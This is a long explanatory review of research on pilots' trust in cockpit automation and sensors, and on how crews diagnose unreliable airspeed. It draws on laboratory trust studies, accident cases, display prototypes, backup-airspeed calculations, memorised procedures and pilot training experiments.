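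People who said they felt more negative when automation failed lost more trust in the other devices. How negative they felt accounted for 21% of the variation in loss of trust in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, sex, income and education did not help predict the loss. The surveys recorded only what people said after reading a paragraph, with no other information about the devices. A passenger might reasonably take a false mask alarm as a small sign of poor maintenance.

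### Attempts to keep trust separate

If people distrust good aids because they lack information about them, telling them how each aid performs should help. Geels, Rice and colleagues tested this in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), using four gauges whose aids were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust.

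Walliser, de Visser and Shaw found a similar result in 2016, in a task where people identified targets with the help of drones. Feedback on every drone stopped participants from trusting all of them equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the rest. Two years later, Kluck and colleagues gave half their participants four drones that looked alike and the other half four that differed in colour, wing shape and size, and distrust spread among the drones in both groups.

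Lopez and colleagues, who review both studies, thought people might separate the aids better if each seemed to be a different character. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, the student could move a slider or leave the setting to a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had four, each with its own name and voice. Every room's automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, but the living room's worked only 60% of the time for the next 48.

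| Average before and after one aid became unreliable | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the unreliable aid, out of 100 | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Trust in the three reliable aids, out of 100 | 46, then 65 | 45, then 42 |
| Trials on which students used the unreliable aid | 35%, then 28% | 35%, then 22% |
| Trials on which students used the reliable aids | 34%, then 51% | 36%, then 35% |

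Lopez and colleagues concluded that the single voice may have encouraged system-wide trust and that the four voices may have encouraged component-specific trust. But distrust did not spread in either group. With one voice, trust in the good aids rose while trust in the bad one fell, which is the opposite of what the gauge studies found. The experiment therefore cannot show that separate voices stop distrust from spreading.

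The rise may have been a contrast effect, in which a good aid looks better beside a bad one. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this. Or the students may have been learning how good the aids were. They heard an aid's feedback only when they had given it a job, so they had used each aid only about four times when they first rated it. After that, the one-voice group used each reliable aid roughly 25 more times without a failure. If learning explains the rise, the one-voice group judged the aids more accurately than the four-voice group, which still gave perfect aids only 42 out of 100.

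The number of voices did not significantly affect the pattern of use, although average use of the reliable aids rose only in the one-voice group. The students also had little need for help, rating their confidence in doing the task alone at over 90 out of 100.

### What it costs to distrust the wrong aids

The following figures are invented. Four aids each advise on a different task, with 100 decisions per task. Each aid is right 95% of the time until one drops to 60%. An unaided operator is right 80% of the time on any task. The table gives the expected number of errors in the 400 decisions.

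| What the operator does | Errors if one aid is faulty | Errors if all four drop to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all four aids | 55 | 160 |
| Ignores only the faulty aid | 35 | 140 |
| Ignores only one good aid by mistake | 70 | no good aid is left |
| Ignores all four aids | 80 | 80 |

If only one of the four aids is faulty, an operator who ignores just that aid makes 35 errors, with five on each of the other three tasks and 20 on the fourth. In the extreme case, an operator who ignores all four aids makes 80 errors, more than one who follows all four. If distrust spread only enough for the operator to reject the good aids' advice a fifth of the time and decide alone, the total would be 44.

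The calculation changes if the operator knows that one aid has become unreliable but cannot tell which. Ignoring an aid prevents 20 errors per 100 decisions if that aid is faulty, because the operator makes 20 errors instead of the aid's 40. If the aid is good, ignoring it adds 15 errors. The operator should therefore ignore an aid only if the chance that it is faulty exceeds 15 ÷ 35, or about 43%. With four equally suspect aids, the chance for each is 25%, so the operator does best to keep following all of them until there is more evidence.

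This assumes that all errors do equal harm. If following a faulty aid could crash the aircraft and ignoring a good one would only add work, the threshold would be far lower.

### When distrust should spread

Researchers usually treat the spread of distrust from one aid to others as a mistake. In their experiments it mostly was, because they programmed the aids to fail independently, so one aid's errors carried no information about the others. But if several aids depend on the same source, an error in one is evidence against all of them.

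The last column of the table gives the errors when a shared fault has cut all four aids to 60%. An operator who ignores only the first aid caught failing makes 140 errors, and one who ignores all four makes 80. If the operator doesn't know whether the fault is shared, then with these figures ignoring all four is better when the chance of a shared fault is above 43%, the same threshold as before. A common-cause failure such as icing could easily raise the chance above that.

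Feedback can quickly show whether the other aids are still reliable. Suppose the operator checks five answers from each of the other three aids and all 15 are right. That would happen about 46% of the time if those aids were still 95% accurate, but only about once in 2,100 times if their accuracy had dropped to 60%. It is therefore a mistake to keep distrusting good aids after dozens of correct answers, and people in the gauge studies with feedback seem to have made it. A pilot with a doubtful airspeed reading seldom gets this kind of feedback and has to rely on knowing how the instruments are connected.

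In the accidents, pilots sometimes needed to distrust more than they did. On Aeroperú 603, they needed to distrust the controller's altitude as well as the altimeters. On Qantas 72, the failure of one box's inertial half was also a reason to suspect its air data half. Muir and Moray found that distrust spread within a component in this way. On West Air Sweden 294, by contrast, the captain's false horizon was no reason to doubt the independent standby horizon.

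A crew therefore needs to adjust its trust in each source separately, but the cockpit layout may not show which information comes from which source. Making aids look or sound separate when they are not can mislead people. For example, a crew could mistake four voices reading out the same false airspeed for four independent confirmations. Lopez and colleagues note that in plants where every subsystem must work for safe operation, a designer may want operators to stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable.

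The example also assumes that the operator's own 80% accuracy does not depend on the source the aids use. That assumption would be false for a pilot relying on the same wrong airspeed reading as the autopilot.

### From students to pilots

The laboratory tasks began after the hardest part of a crew's work, which is finding the bad source. In the lighting experiment, the assistant told the student that it had failed to adjust the lights in the living room, so the student knew which aid was bad and only had to decide how much to trust the others. A cockpit crew has to find the bad source before component-specific trust is possible. The milk plant task came closer to this difficulty, because a wrong reading could come from either the pump or its display.

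The aids were also far less reliable than aircraft equipment. An aid that is wrong 30% or 40% of the time gives people many failures to learn from within an hour. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) puts the reliability requirement for civil avionics at about one catastrophic fault in a billion. Airline pilots may go for years without seeing a particular sensor fail. They have much more experience of each instrument working, which could protect their trust in the others when one fails, but the failure may also shock them more.

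Hobbs and Li cite a study of a system that takes control from fighter pilots to stop them flying into the ground. One of those pilots thought a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots switch it off. This is one person's prediction about one aid, so it is weak evidence about whether distrust would spread to other aids. But it suggests that high stakes and professional training do not guarantee a measured response to a failure.

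Experience and workload may also have opposite effects on how well people judge each component separately. Lopez and colleagues note that only three of the studies ran over several days, and these are among the few in which people did so. In most of the others, undergraduates used an unfamiliar system for about an hour. This suggests that pilots, who know their aircraft well, would distinguish between its parts better than the students did. However, distrust spread more in studies with time pressure or a second task, and a crew with a failing aircraft has both. Lopez and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, since the studies differed in many other ways.

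Professional crews have responded differently to a partly failed system. After the heading fault in the Man4Gen simulator, two 747 crews stopped using the autopilot entirely, while another resumed using it.

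## Tests of displays and automatic diagnosis

Designers can reduce the amount of diagnosis pilots must do by changing what the aircraft reports or by having a computer do part of the work. Qantas flight 32 shows how much a crew may otherwise have to diagnose. On 4 November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's four engines broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems, according to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

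The debris damaged about 650 wires, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that most of the affected systems failed because of damaged wiring rather than a direct hit. A cut wire can disable a system or cut off only the signal that reports its condition, so the crew could not always tell from a fault message which had happened. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings. One message concerned two of the engines still running, which had gone into a degraded mode.

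The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had grown tired of reacting to the alerts. In passages from his book quoted in *Learning from Success*, he remembered Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director during the Apollo 13 emergency, asking what still worked on the spacecraft. De Crespigny asked the same about his aircraft and found the problem much easier to think about. The crew returned safely to Singapore.

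Looking for what works also gives a crew a reason to question instructions. The crew got an alert to switch off the hydraulic pumps on engine 4, although the hydraulic system they supplied was still working. According to a reader's question on the captain's website (QF32, *Technical*, 2015), the captain asked everyone to think for some seconds before pressing the switch, because switching off the pumps would remove a backup.

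This is one captain's account of a success, and five pilots were in the cockpit to share the work. His question doesn't avoid the catch-22 either, because a pilot still has to believe some indication to conclude that a system works. But it does shorten the list, because a crew preparing to land needs to know whether the aircraft can steer, slow down and stop, and can leave many of the broken parts unexplained.

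### Reporting what the aircraft can still do

In *Airplane Capabilities*, Mumaw, Feary and Fucke proposed building this approach into the cockpit. They reviewed the latest cockpits from Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Bombardier and Gulfstream and found that nearly all alerts still name a failed component. If several components fail, the crew gets several alerts, works through a checklist for each, and must work out the combined consequences with little help.

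Their prototype works out the consequences and reports them as changes to the aircraft's capabilities, such as navigating precisely, keeping ice off or stopping on the runway. It then compares the remaining capabilities with the flight plan. In their example, an airliner is cruising towards Oklahoma City, where it is due to fly a satellite-based approach, when one electrical bus fails. A bus is a shared supply line, and its loss produces 14 alerts:

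- the bus itself, and a second bus that depends on it;
- the autothrottle, the automatic brakes and one engine's electronic control;
- two fuel pumps and a valve that regulates cabin pressure;
- the windshear and ground-proximity warnings;
- the heaters for a window, a temperature probe, the left angle-of-attack vane and the captain's pitot and static probes.

The display reduces these to four affected areas: autoflight, surveillance, ice protection and approach access. The failure also disables the functions that steer the aircraft along a programmed route and descent, so the crew can no longer fly the satellite-based approach. The display marks that approach as incompatible and lists the others to the same runway, and the crew selects one that uses radio beams from the ground. The checklists restore only the autothrottle. When thunderstorms develop near the airport, the display adds a message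 because the aircraft no longer has windshear warnings or full ice protection.

It also distinguishes what the aircraft cannot do from what the rules do not allow. An aircraft that has lost one of its two GPS receivers may not be authorised to fly a satellite-based approach, but it can still fly one, and the crew might need to know that in an emergency.

A summary can hide details the crew will want later. "Ice protection" covers both the window heater and the captain's pitot heater, for example. An iced window is obvious, but an iced pitot tube produces false data. A crew about to enter cloud would need to know that the captain's airspeed and left angle of attack readings were the most likely to go wrong. Mumaw and colleagues accept that information about individual components can be useful, but they aimed to help crews decide where and how to land.

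The prototype also translates only failures that the aircraft has detected. If ice blocks a pitot tube and the source marks its false airspeed as valid, there is no detected failure to translate, and every capability will appear intact. Mumaw and colleagues had not decided whether to show all capabilities or only the lost ones. Showing only the lost ones keeps the display uncluttered, but an empty space can mean either that everything works or that the aircraft has missed a fault.

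They built the displays in a simulator but reported no trial with pilots, and they left the comparison with existing cockpits to later work. Their example therefore shows how the translation works but does not establish whether it helps.

### Thirty-two pilots and a map of the consequences

In the doctoral thesis *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Delft University of Technology), Reitsma (2025) tested displays based on a similar idea. Thirty-two Dutch airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 each handled four sets of failures in a simulator, two with the new displays and two with a conventional design that had modern alerts and electronic checklists.

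The new displays coloured the parts of the map that the aircraft should avoid in its current state. They marked unsuitable airports and drew the calculated landing distance against the runway. A separate list showed which functions the aircraft had lost and which depended on one remaining system.

Pilots had as much time as they wanted to decide where to land. Reitsma counted a decision as informed only if the pilot showed awareness of every relevant factor, whichever airport they chose.

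| Failure | Informed decisions, conventional displays | Informed decisions, new displays |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo fire | 7 of 14 | 11 of 15 |
| Hot air leak that disabled wing ice protection | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Loss of one hydraulic system and the anti-skid brakes | 1 of 14 | 3 of 16 |
| Loss of a generator and an electrical bus | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 12 of 57 (21%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

That is a large improvement, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. Every pilot used the conventional displays first and then alternated, so the runs with the new displays always came after more practice. The new displays had also been built to show many of the factors on Reitsma's list.

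Most of the improvement came from helping pilots locate hazardous weather. Warnings of ice and turbulence arrived as coded text with coordinates, and pilots with conventional displays often got the locations wrong. After the air leak, three of 14 pilots with conventional displays correctly located the icing area, compared with 12 of the 14 who saw it on a map. After the electrical failure, three of 15 pilots with conventional displays correctly located the turbulence, compared with all 15 with the new displays. The list of lost functions also helped. Eight of the 15 pilots with conventional displays planned to use automatic brakes that no longer worked, compared with two of the 15 with the new displays.

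#### Consequences without causes

The new displays did little to improve diagnosis. In the hydraulic scenario, the hydraulic leak and the anti-skid failure were separate faults that each lengthened the landing. Only three of the 14 pilots with conventional displays and four of the 16 with the new ones realised this.

After the electrical failure, pilots with the new displays tended to take longer to name the underlying fault, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The conventional checklist menu put the failed generator drive at the top, while the new display gave pilots a longer list that mixed checklists with consequences. Pilots with the new displays completed an average of 12.4 of the 16 checklists, against 7 for the other group. Some pilots in the other group had recognised that most of the alerts were consequences of one failure and that no checklist would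 restore those systems. The pilots with the new displays also took about six minutes longer to reach a decision and reported a higher workload. In the other three scenarios, neither workload nor total time differed significantly.

Some pilots also accepted the new displays' conclusions without knowing the reasons for them. The runway at the planned destination was slippery enough to lengthen the landing. In the hydraulic scenario, six pilots with conventional displays took this into account, but only two with the new displays did, probably because the display had already done the calculation. In the cargo fire scenario, one pilot ruled out an airport solely because of its colour on the display. The colour was right, since the airport's fire service was too small for a 737, but a pilot who does not know the reason for a colour cannot notice when it is wrong.

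The displays in Reitsma's scenarios were meant to be correct. When a pilot chose the wrong option in a checklist, however, the display could lack warnings it should have shown. Pilots made four such errors in the 128 runs, and Reitsma excluded the affected runs because they were no longer comparable. Excluding them was a sensible way to measure the benefit of a correct display, but it removed the cases that would have shown how pilots respond to a misleading one.

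### Checklists that carry themselves out

In another experiment for the thesis, Reitsma automated part of the response to a failure. Electronic checklists on aircraft such as the Boeing 787 already detect whether a pilot has moved a switch. If the aircraft could move the switch too, a pilot could start the checklist with one press and watch a progress bar. Reitsma estimated that 39% of checklist items could be automated this way.

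The prototype left the most serious steps to the pilot: those that need both pilots' agreement, those that cannot be reversed, and operating any switch under a protective guard. The hydraulic pump switch on Qantas 32 was guarded, so under these rules the crew would still have had their few seconds to think.

Fourteen 737 pilots took part, and Reitsma analysed the results of 12, six with the automated checklist and six without. The pilots dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic leak. The median time spent on checklists was 31% shorter with the automated checklist in the electrical failure (501 seconds against 729) and 42% shorter in the leak (187 seconds against 322).

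The time saving is convincing, but the evidence on side effects is weaker. Workload and awareness ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with six pilots in each, even a substantial difference could have gone undetected. Median awareness scores were lower with automation in both scenarios, and all the pilots who used it wanted more feedback about what it had done.

A faster checklist is useful only if it is the right one. On Qantas 72, following the first displayed instruction replaced the captain's attitude data but left the false air data connected to the flight controls. An automatic checklist would have done the same thing sooner and given the pilots fewer chances to notice that a step had not had the expected effect.

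### Backup airspeed

Some aircraft do part of the fault isolation themselves. The simplest method is voting, which fails when the majority is wrong, as on Lufthansa 1829. A better check compares the measured airspeeds with a speed calculated from something other than air pressure. If ice blocks two pitot tubes and both give the same false reading, this comparison can show that both are wrong.

The usual method works backwards from lift. In steady flight the wing must support the aircraft's weight, and the lift it produces depends on speed and angle of attack. If a computer knows the angle and the weight, it can solve for the speed:

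V = √(2nW ÷ ρ₀SC)

Here W is the weight the crew entered before departure, minus the fuel burned since. The lift as a multiple of the weight is n, which accelerometers measure. ρ₀ is the standard sea-level air density and S is the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, a measure of how strongly the wing is lifting, which the computer looks up from the angle of attack, the flap setting and the Mach number.

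Airbus offers a backup speed scale of this kind on older types such as the A330. After the crew switch off all three air data sources, coloured bands replace the normal airspeed scale and show whether the speed is safe, too low or too high. Crews are not meant to use it above 25,000 feet, so it would not have been available at 35,000 feet, where Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings. Switching off the sources also removes most envelope protection. The Boeing 787 switches scales automatically when its computers find the measured airspeeds invalid, and labels the replacement as a speed based on angle of attack.

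With the Airbus scale, the pilots have to decide that the airspeeds are unreliable before they get the backup, while on the 787 they have to notice the label and understand what the new number depends on.

#### When the backup fails too

Mistakes in the weight have a fairly small effect. If the crew entered a weight 10% too low, the calculated speed would be about 5% too low, or 237 knots instead of 250.

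An error in the angle of attack matters more, especially at high speed. Lift is roughly proportional to how far the wing is above the angle at which it produces none. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 knots with its wing 6° above that angle, and the vane reads 1° too high. The computer then calculates 250 × √(6 ÷ 7), or about 231 knots. At 354 knots the same aircraft needs only 3°, and the same vane error gives 354 × √(3 ÷ 4), or about 306. An error of 19 knots has become one of 48. (These figures ignore the effects of compressed air at high Mach numbers, which add further uncertainty.)

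A stuck vane is worse. If the angle never changes, the calculated speed in level flight stays constant except for a slow drift as fuel burns off, much like the reading from a sealed pitot tube. If the aircraft accelerates, the correct airspeed readings will move away from the calculated speed, and a computer that put too much weight on the calculation could reject good data.

The backup therefore helps most when the vanes and the pitot tubes fail for different reasons. Ice can affect both, so both have heaters, which may share a power supply. In the NASA example, one bus failure switched off the heaters for both the captain's pitot probe and the left angle-of-attack vane. If ice then affected both, the measured speed on the left side and a backup based on the left vane could be wrong at the same time. A designer can reduce this risk by using vanes on both sides with separate power supplies,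 or by adding an estimate that uses neither kind of sensor.

The computer also needs a limit above which a difference counts as a fault. With the 1° vane error above, a limit of 15 knots would reject a correct airspeed reading at 250 knots. A limit of 50 knots would avoid that but would miss a blocked pitot tube that read 40 knots too high. Waiting a few seconds before rejecting a source filters out brief disturbances, but on West Air Sweden 294 the false attitude led to a nose-down command after about three seconds.

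### Assistants that suggest a diagnosis

An automatic monitor checks for the faults its designers anticipated, while an AI assistant might combine more kinds of evidence and suggest an explanation for a pattern that no checklist covers. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots about such systems for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. The interviews took place in 2021, before the current generation of language models. Three of the pilots were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth had flown for an airline.

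All four were open to the idea of an assistant and could imagine it helping to diagnose errors or find options in a complicated situation. Their main worry was that it would work well on an easy flight and become a burden on a hard one. It might not detect what the pilot was trying to do, and the pilot would have to dismiss its alerts or type in information at the busiest moment. One had flown with a research prototype and said he would have thrown a human co-pilot out of the cockpit for performing as it did.

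The pilots also wanted to know why a system made a suggestion, especially when they disagreed with it. One said he could get an idea of a young co-pilot's ability by talking to them, and asked how an AI system would show its own. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations and trust came up less often than whether the system could handle real operations at all.

Four interviews can reveal concerns, but not how common they are or whether an assistant would improve diagnosis. The pilots were also discussing an imagined system, which most pictured as close to a human colleague.

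The European regulator, EASA, had given explanations a more central place. According to Zhang and colleagues, its first AI roadmap centred on trustworthiness and treated explainability as a requirement to be developed for certification. EASA expected people and AI to work together in the cockpit for a period before any move to full autonomy in the more distant future. During that period the crew would have to judge the AI's advice, so the AI would need to give them a basis for doing so.

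#### One more part to trust

An assistant may add to the problem it is meant to solve, because pilots who already have to judge whether sensors, computers, displays and alerts are wrong must now judge its diagnosis too. In Reiter's terms, the assistant is another component that may be abnormal. If it takes its airspeed from the same source as the captain's display, it may give a confident explanation of a false reading instead of detecting that the reading is false. People whose assistant is occasionally wrong may also start to distrust other equipment, as happened in several of the laboratory studies.

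The usual reply is that the crew can check the assistant if it uses independent inputs and shows its evidence. The value of that check depends heavily on the inputs being independent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two airspeed sources disagree on 1,000 flights. The assistant correctly identifies the faulty source 95% of the time. The pilots do their own check by comparing each reading with the speed expected from the aircraft's pitch and thrust, and they are right 90% of the time.

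If the errors are independent, the assistant and the pilots will agree on 860 flights and both be wrong on only five of those. They will disagree on the other 140, so the crew will know the diagnosis is unsettled and can keep flying by pitch and thrust while they look for more evidence. But if the pilots' check repeats the assistant's calculation from the same data, the two will agree on all 1,000 flights and be wrong on 50, with no disagreement to warn the crew.

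The reply succeeds only when the crew have a second way to reach the answer, and Reitsma's hydraulic scenario shows that they may not have one. The new displays calculated the landing distance for an aircraft with reduced flaps and no anti-skid brakes, a combination missing from the pilots' tables. The display's figure was right, but several pilots who tried to check it could not reproduce it, became suspicious and made very cautious estimates of their own. The pilots who relied on the display's figure finished about five minutes sooner, on average, than those with conventional displays.

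The crew also have to look at the evidence. In the cargo fire, the new displays explained why the nearest airport was unsuitable, but only in a menu the pilot had to open with a button. Two of the 15 pilots never opened it and remained unaware of the problem. Another opened it, misread it and concluded that the airport's fire service was adequate. An assistant that names a faulty airspeed source would therefore do better to show its reason beside the diagnosis, in a form the pilot can compare with the displays at a glance. For example, it could show the speed that the current pitch and thrust should give.

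## Tests of procedures and training

Pilots can estimate their speed from pitch and thrust without an assistant, and manufacturers base their procedures for unreliable airspeed on this. The crew first puts the aircraft into a state that is safe whichever airspeed source has failed, then compares the sources.

### Flying safely before finding the fault

For the Boeing 737 MAX, *CAD2021-B737-19* (2021), the directive under which China let the aircraft fly again, sets out the steps that pilots must know by heart:

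1. Disengage the autopilot.
2. Disengage the autothrottle.
3. Switch off both flight directors, the guidance bars that show a pilot where to point the nose.
4. With the landing gear up, set 10° nose-up and 80% N1 if the flaps are extended, or 4° and 75% N1 if they are up.

N1 is the speed of an engine's fan as a percentage of a reference speed, and pilots use it as a measure of thrust. The first three steps prevent equipment that may be using a false airspeed from flying the aircraft or guiding the pilots. The fourth lets the pilots fly at a safe speed without an airspeed reading. They then open the handbook, check the probe heaters and look for a reliable source of airspeed.

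Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) gives an older version of the comparison, in a procedure that lets a crew finish the flight without finding the fault. The pilots check both main airspeed displays against the standby indicator and treat a display as unreliable if it differs from the standby by more than 15 knots. If they find a good source, they switch the bad side to an alternate. If they can't, they fly by pitch and thrust settings from a table in the manual. For the landing, they use glideslope guidance where the airport has it, and check their speed against the inertial system's ground speed and the reported wind.

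The comparison has a weakness, because it relies on the standby indicator to check the other two. If ice blocks only the standby's pitot tube, the rule leads pilots to reject two good displays. The manual also warns that false overspeed warnings and false inputs to the autopilot and autothrottle may continue after the pilots switch sources.

The two versions also differ in when pilots disconnect the automation. On the 767, they first checked pitch and thrust, and disconnected it only if these were abnormal for the phase of flight. A crew in steady cruise could therefore avoid flying by hand, but had to make a judgement at a confusing moment. Under the MAX procedure, pilots always disconnect the automation, so they need not make that judgement but must fly manually.

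### Why pitch and thrust settle the speed

An aircraft's pitch, θ, is the sum of its angle of attack, α, and the angle at which it is climbing, γ. In steady flight at a shallow angle, the lift must equal the weight, and any thrust left over after overcoming drag must go into the climb:

½ρ₀V²SC(α) = W

thrust − drag = W sin γ

The symbols are the same as in the backup airspeed calculation, where V is the speed and W is the weight. When a pilot fixes pitch and thrust at a given weight, altitude and flap setting, only the speed and the climb angle are unknown, and the two equations determine both.

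The aircraft also tends to return to that speed. If it is too slow, the wing cannot support the weight at that pitch, so the aircraft starts to descend. The air then meets the wing from further below, which increases the lift, and gravity helps the engines speed it up. If the aircraft is too fast, it climbs and gravity slows it down.

The aircraft in the backup airspeed example flies at 250 knots with its wing 6° above the angle at which it produces no lift. If level flight at that speed needs a pitch of 4°, and the pilot holds that pitch with thrust that exceeds drag by 1.7% of the weight, the aircraft climbs at about 1°. The wing is then 5° above its zero-lift angle, and the speed settles at 250 × √(6 ÷ 5), or about 274 knots. If thrust falls short of drag by the same amount, the speed settles at about 231 knots. On an airliner with drag of about 6% of its weight, these are thrust errors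 of nearly 30%, so even a rough thrust setting gives a usable speed.

Weight also affects speed. If the same aircraft were 20% lighter, with thrust adjusted to keep it level at 4°, it would fly at about 224 knots. The handbook tables therefore have separate settings for different weights and altitudes, but no one can memorise a table. *B737 Airspeed Unreliable?* (FlyingStone, 2019), posted on a pilots' forum, includes a passage from Boeing's training manual according to which the memorised settings are meant to work at all weights and altitudes. *Brand new Boeing unreliable airspeed procedure* (PPRuNeUser0190, 2014), posted on the same forum, includes notes from a Boeing symposium that give the aim as keeping the aircraft within its limits until the crew can reach the checklist. The memorised settings therefore keep the speed within a safe range, and the crew can then use the tables to set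 it more exactly.

The procedure's pitch and thrust settings can differ a good deal from those in normal cruise. In *737 airspeed unreliable QRH* (2015), an anonymous 737 pilot reported cruising at 40,000 feet with 2.5° of pitch and 89% N1. Changing to 4° and 75% would slow that aircraft and eventually make it descend. If the airspeed indication is lost for only a minute in cruise, leaving pitch and thrust roughly unchanged disturbs the flight less, and most crews in the French investigators' pitot-icing cases did that.

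### When the procedure is not safe

The procedure depends on a correct attitude display. Ice in a pitot tube does not affect the gyroscopes that measure attitude, but on West Air Sweden 294 the captain's attitude display was wrong. A pilot who lowered the nose until that display showed 4° would have dived. The 767 checklist warns that altitude, vertical speed and some thrust readings may be wrong along with the airspeed, but it does not mention attitude. Some faults corrupt attitude and airspeed together, so it is worth glancing at the standby horizon before setting any pitch.

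The pilots also have to recognise that the airspeed is unreliable. The 767 checklist lists likely signs, including simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings, a disagreement between the speeds or altitudes, and a message about the rudder system. This lets a crew treat a burst of seemingly unrelated alerts as one problem. After the MAX accidents, Boeing added an angle-of-attack disagreement to the 737's list, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The board wanted the FAA to consider putting the names of the disagreement alerts in the checklist's title, as on the 747, so that pilots who saw one would know which checklist to open.

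Envelope protection stays on when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, the flight-control computers pushed the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. On the original 737 MAX, MCAS could activate after the crew disengaged the autopilot and then retracted the flaps.

Then the pilots have to fly accurately by hand, possibly after years of using the autopilot for most of every flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) found that pilots kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. They kept the thinking skills needed for manual flight less well, and how well they kept them seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. These results are encouraging about pilots' ability to hold a pitch, but less so about their ability to decide which display to believe at the same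 time.

### How crews have applied it

Accident and incident records suggest that crews often do not use the procedure. The French investigators found no sign of the memorised actions in their pitot-icing cases. On Lion Air 610, the captain called for the actions, but the first officer did not perform them.

The captain of Ethiopian 302 twice tried to engage the autopilot at 400 feet, the opposite of the first step in the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He also lowered the nose to 7° or 8° in response to the stick shaker. *Official Report*, a passage of investigation text on a pilots' forum, says the airspeed disagreement message, which called for that checklist, appeared on both displays five seconds after the stick shaker started. The flight recorder had not stored the message, so investigators worked out its timing by calculation and with a Boeing simulator. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south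 east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that nothing on the voice recorder showed that either pilot had seen the message.

He had some basis for trying. Boeing's training manual also advised pilots to use the automation as much as possible to reduce workload when something had gone wrong. That advice is good for an engine failure but bad for a false airspeed, so a pilot has to recognise the fault to know which instruction applies. Setting 80% N1 would also have limited the rise in speed, and the crew might later have been able to turn the trim wheel by hand.

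Pilots make similar mistakes without the noise and the time pressure. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots at a US airline on five memorised checklists in a tabletop exercise. Some misidentified the failure, some chose the wrong checklist and some got the steps wrong. The exercise had no cockpit indications to prompt the pilots' memory, so the error rate in an aircraft could be lower or higher.

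After two crashes, and before the MAX returned to service, regulators tested its checklist with airline pilots of varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. According to the Federal Register (2020), the evaluation identified three areas of the checklist for possible refinement. The trial with ordinary crews was an improvement on Boeing's tests of its original assumptions about MCAS, which did not include the accompanying alerts.

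### Practice with and without warning

Airlines train pilots for failures, but often in ways the pilots can predict. Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect of this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three events from their regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both as usually presented in training and in a less predictable form. A short article, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), is about this study.

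When the events were presented in the usual form, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Each pilot was tested under both conditions, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. Pilots who know what is about to happen do not need to recognise it, but the unreliable-airspeed procedure depends on recognition, which the study does not show how to train.

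Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared predictable practice with unpredictable, varied practice. Twenty airline pilots practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, which was unfamiliar to most of them. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten were told only that something would fail, and the researchers varied the type of failure, the timing and the wind. Both groups practised for about 30 minutes.

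In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the controls could not counter the uneven thrust, so pilots had to land fast, approach steeply with little power, or reduce power on the good engine. No one had taught the pilots how to land in this condition.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
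| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds (5 pilots) | 24 seconds (7 pilots) |

The difference in landings is very large for a change that took no extra time. Three pilots from the predictable group added power when the controls stopped responding, which made the problem worse. Varied practice improved how pilots flew the damaged aircraft, but the study gives little evidence that it made their diagnosis faster. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the failures, and many pilots never named the rudder.

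During practice, the varied group took longer to identify some of the failures. The method probably works for the same reason it slowed them down, which is that they had to reason about symptoms that had already been explained to the other group. An airline that judged its training by how pilots performed on the day of practice would therefore prefer the less effective method.

The test came soon after the practice, so the result needs repeating with a longer gap between them. The assignment was also not fully random, because Landman and colleagues moved three experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the two groups. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice, so they had already experienced the main danger of the test, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

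#### Two minutes to name a false airspeed

Landman and colleagues also gave every pilot a false airspeed to check that the groups were otherwise alike. From lift-off, the displayed speed fell behind the real speed by one more knot every second. The pilots had no checklist, but they could compare the displayed speed with the pitch, the vertical speed, the ground speed and the feel of the controls.

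Of the 19 pilots with valid results, 18 identified the speed indicator as the problem. They took about 127 seconds on average, longer than West Air Sweden 294's entire descent. If the error kept growing, the display was by then more than 120 knots too low in an aircraft that should have been flying at 130. Some pilots may have had doubts earlier, since the recorded time ran until they named the indicator.

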